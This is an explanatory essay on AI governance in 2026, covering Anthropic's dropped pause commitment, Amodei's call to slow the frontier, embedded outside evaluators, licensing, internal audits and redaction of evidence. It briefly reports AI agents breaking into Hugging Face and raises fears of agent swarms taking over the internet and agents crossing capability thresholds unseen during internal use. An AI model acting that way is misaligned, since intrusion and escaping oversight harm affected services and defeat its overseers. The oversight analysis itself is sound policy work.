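The companies could also enforce the rule themselves, because they face the same choice with every new model. A company that skips review gains $500 million once, but if its rival then stops reviewing too, it loses $3 billion on every later model. This threat works only if the rival notices the skipped review, and a company can use a new model internally for months before anyone outside sees it.

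### When one company's restraint helps

Suppose a careful company's review lowers its own chance of causing a disaster from 10% to 3%. Its rival, which also started at 10%, uses the delay to take the lead and cuts more corners. If the rival's risk rises above 17%, the review has made the world less safe overall, because the rival has added more than the 7 percentage points of risk that the careful company removed.

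Restraint is more likely to help if competitors copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. GovAI counts eleven other companies that have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first. This is good evidence that companies copy practices that cost them little at the time, but weaker evidence that they would copy an expensive delay.

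Competition is a much better argument against an open-ended pause than against a short review before release. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A two-day review uses up very little of such a lead.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

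Under its original policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI, Anthropic reasoned that if it slowed down and others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In terms of the example, Anthropic expected its rivals' risk to rise past the break-even point.

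The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, since the admission could trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it had hoped each threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models came close to thresholds without clearly passing them, so its case was weak. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question for biological risks, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Government action was slow, and some of the strictest security measures looked impossible for one company to achieve alone.

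The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps existing safeguards in the first group but moves protection against governments stealing Anthropic's models to the second, so Anthropic will adopt that protection only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

The old policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and tightens them if rivals behave well. If every company took this approach, they could all keep their promises without any of them tightening its safeguards.

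The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on and made later agreements between companies and governments harder. He credits Anthropic for saying so openly, but points out that the old exception read like an emergency measure, while the company is now willing to reach a dangerous threshold first. Some people already distrusted the policy. In May 2025, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt criticised Anthropic for loosening a rule on theft by employees about a week before announcing that it had met the stricter security standard. Anthropic called that change minor.

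Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, thinks the specific commitments were always a mistake. GovAI's reviewers disliked the change at first, but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. Oliver Habryka, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the old policy was unworkable but that people should still hold Anthropic accountable for abandoning it.

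Anthropic's defenders have a good case that pausing alone might have achieved little, but a company that has withdrawn one promise will find it harder to persuade a rival to hold back in return for a new one. Anthropic could have kept more of its less burdensome promises. GovAI suggests requiring the board to approve any deployment above a certain capability level, which would be a real human review and would take days rather than months.

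### The call for a slower pace

Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to keep training models, but to take enough time to make them safe and to let outsiders confirm it.

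His plan has three steps. First, each leading developer gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the essay and promised evaluators the same access, Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported it, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also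 disagreed with the proposal.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk, though supportive, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse, but it would leave the most capable agents working where outsiders can't see them.

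On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. Its signatories agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside evaluator and oversight by a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no common auditor or single testing method.

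Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models that autumn, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. But on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reported that the company had also delayed internal use of one frontier model and planned to move another 100 employees to safety work. Meanwhile, Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

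### How far the evaluators have got

METR's six embedded staff had started work by 15 October. Their access is broad but excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models, according to a Reuters report on NDTV. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level study narrow questions and need permission to publish, while those at the second level see more and can publish without permission.

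In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it was also working with the consultancy Accenture and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. It wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, however. Before the announcement, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

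METR's November study of Anthropic's pace of research was done under an earlier, separate arrangement, so it isn't a test of the new one. The study's terms also let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't public, whereas Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions for the embedded team.

On 3 December, thezvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the plan had not fully delivered what Amodei promised. He said developers were doing good things but withholding full employee-like access to protect their intellectual property. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Anthropic's main internal platform had about 30,000 agents at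 work in August, or about 5,000 for each evaluator. The six can still check whether the company's monitoring works and read its most important test results, which is probably the best use of their time.

### Licences and legal duties

Under a licensing system, a developer would need a regulator's permission before training or deploying a powerful model. Amodei's November proposals come close to this. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, they include mandatory risk assessments before training or internal use, and government power to block unsafe models.

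A licence is a strong form of review, but the regulator doesn't learn about a model until the developer applies for one. If an agent crossed a threshold during internal use, perhaps after an automated search had rewritten its scaffold overnight, the regulator would not know. Monitoring large purchases of chips or electricity wouldn't help much, because such a search needs no new training run. To catch such cases, the licence would have to cover the whole laboratory and let inspectors see its internal test scores at any time.

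Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would hold this power. He also expects established companies, which have many lawyers, to write the rules in their own favour. These are good reasons to allow appeals and keep companies out of drafting the tests, but they don't show that companies would do better without a regulator.

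A company under a legal duty still decides whether to comply, and is punished afterwards if it doesn't. California already receives summaries of companies' internal risk assessments, but a state that relies on a company's own reports will learn that the company has crossed a capability threshold only if the company reports it, an employee speaks up or something goes wrong. Thezvi doubts that anyone could write reporting rules that a determined company couldn't game.

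Larger penalties would give companies more reason to report. Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI safety laws. Fear of investor lawsuits may be one reason Anthropic disclosed its own threshold crossing.

Amodei also wants a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on models that advance the frontier, with an exception for safety work. If a company finished such a model every six weeks, roughly Anthropic's pace between July and October, a 90-day wait would always keep at least its two newest models out of AI research. A 14-day wait would keep the newest out for only a third of the time.

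This rule would be fairly easy to check, because computing records show which model did which job on which day. Someone would still have to decide which models advance the frontier, and the wait would achieve little unless people used it to examine the model.

Federal legislation has largely stalled, though Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Some of them want to go much further than Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

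### Audits from inside

An auditor with access to internal systems is the most likely to notice when a model has crossed a capability threshold without the public knowing. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. METR, which saw the scores of unreleased models, found a clear acceleration.

METR published its doubts about Anthropic's July models in November, almost four months after the date its assessment covered. Embedded staff could respond much more quickly if the company's systems alerted them whenever an internal model or agent passed a set score. They would need to check that the company ran the test properly and that no researchers were working outside the monitored systems.

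An auditor who finds that an agent has crossed a threshold can report it, but at Anthropic the auditor can't stop the work. Audits would therefore work best alongside a law that requires the company to pause the work after such a report until a regulator has looked at the evidence. The regulator should also choose or at least approve the auditors, because a company that picks its own can replace the strictest ones.

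### Agreements between companies and between states

Companies could agree to review their agents on the same terms, or adopt common limits like those OpenAI has proposed. But rivals that agree to slow down may be breaking US competition law. Amodei has suggested that the government issue waivers.

Each company would also want proof that the others were keeping the agreement. Without outside evaluators, they would learn that a competitor had secretly crossed a threshold only through a leak, a surprisingly good new product or an employee who changed jobs. If the same evaluators worked inside every company, they could confirm that each was complying without revealing its secrets to the others. OpenAI's promise to accept evaluators makes this possible at two of the leading developers, but if the agreement left out Google, Google would gain the advantage that company B gets by skipping review.

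An agreement between states is the hardest kind to verify. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help after an accident, but a government that wanted to hide that one of its agents had crossed a threshold would not use it. The other side would need spies, or inspectors with access to laboratories and their computing records, to find out. Counting chips and data centres from outside would show how much computing power a country had, but not what its agents had learned to do.

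Amodei estimates that US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait stopped all progress, it would use up between a quarter and half of that lead. The actual loss should be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research, but the losses would add up over several models. Amodei would therefore keep restrictions on chip exports while seeking an agreement. He considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable.

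### Does publishing the evidence help rivals?

Enforcing a review requirement takes evidence. But Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence, partly because publishing it risked what McCandlish, in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, called "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If rivals used the evidence to advance faster, a review meant to reduce risk would increase it. This danger is greatest when nothing limits the rivals' pace, so binding rules would make publishing the evidence safer.

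But the public needs to know how large the speed-up was, how uncertain the estimate is and whether the company has crossed its threshold. A company can disclose this while revealing little about the methods behind the speed-up, which are what rivals want to know. METR's estimate of 1.9 reveals almost nothing about methods, and Anthropic had itself published an estimate of 1.7 for an earlier set of models. The objection therefore justifies withholding technical details, but not how close a company is to its own threshold.

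Redactions limit outside scrutiny even when the reason for them is sound. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If more readers had seen that evidence, they might have resolved some of the ambiguity or shown that METR had chosen the wrong interpretation. METR listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

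Anthropic's reasons for the redactions were partly commercial, so it shouldn't decide alone what to withhold. A regulator could read the full version and rule on each redaction, and a second team of evaluators could study the same evidence without seeing METR's conclusions. Anthropic could also agree to publish the redacted material after a year or so, when most of the methods would be too old to help a rival much.
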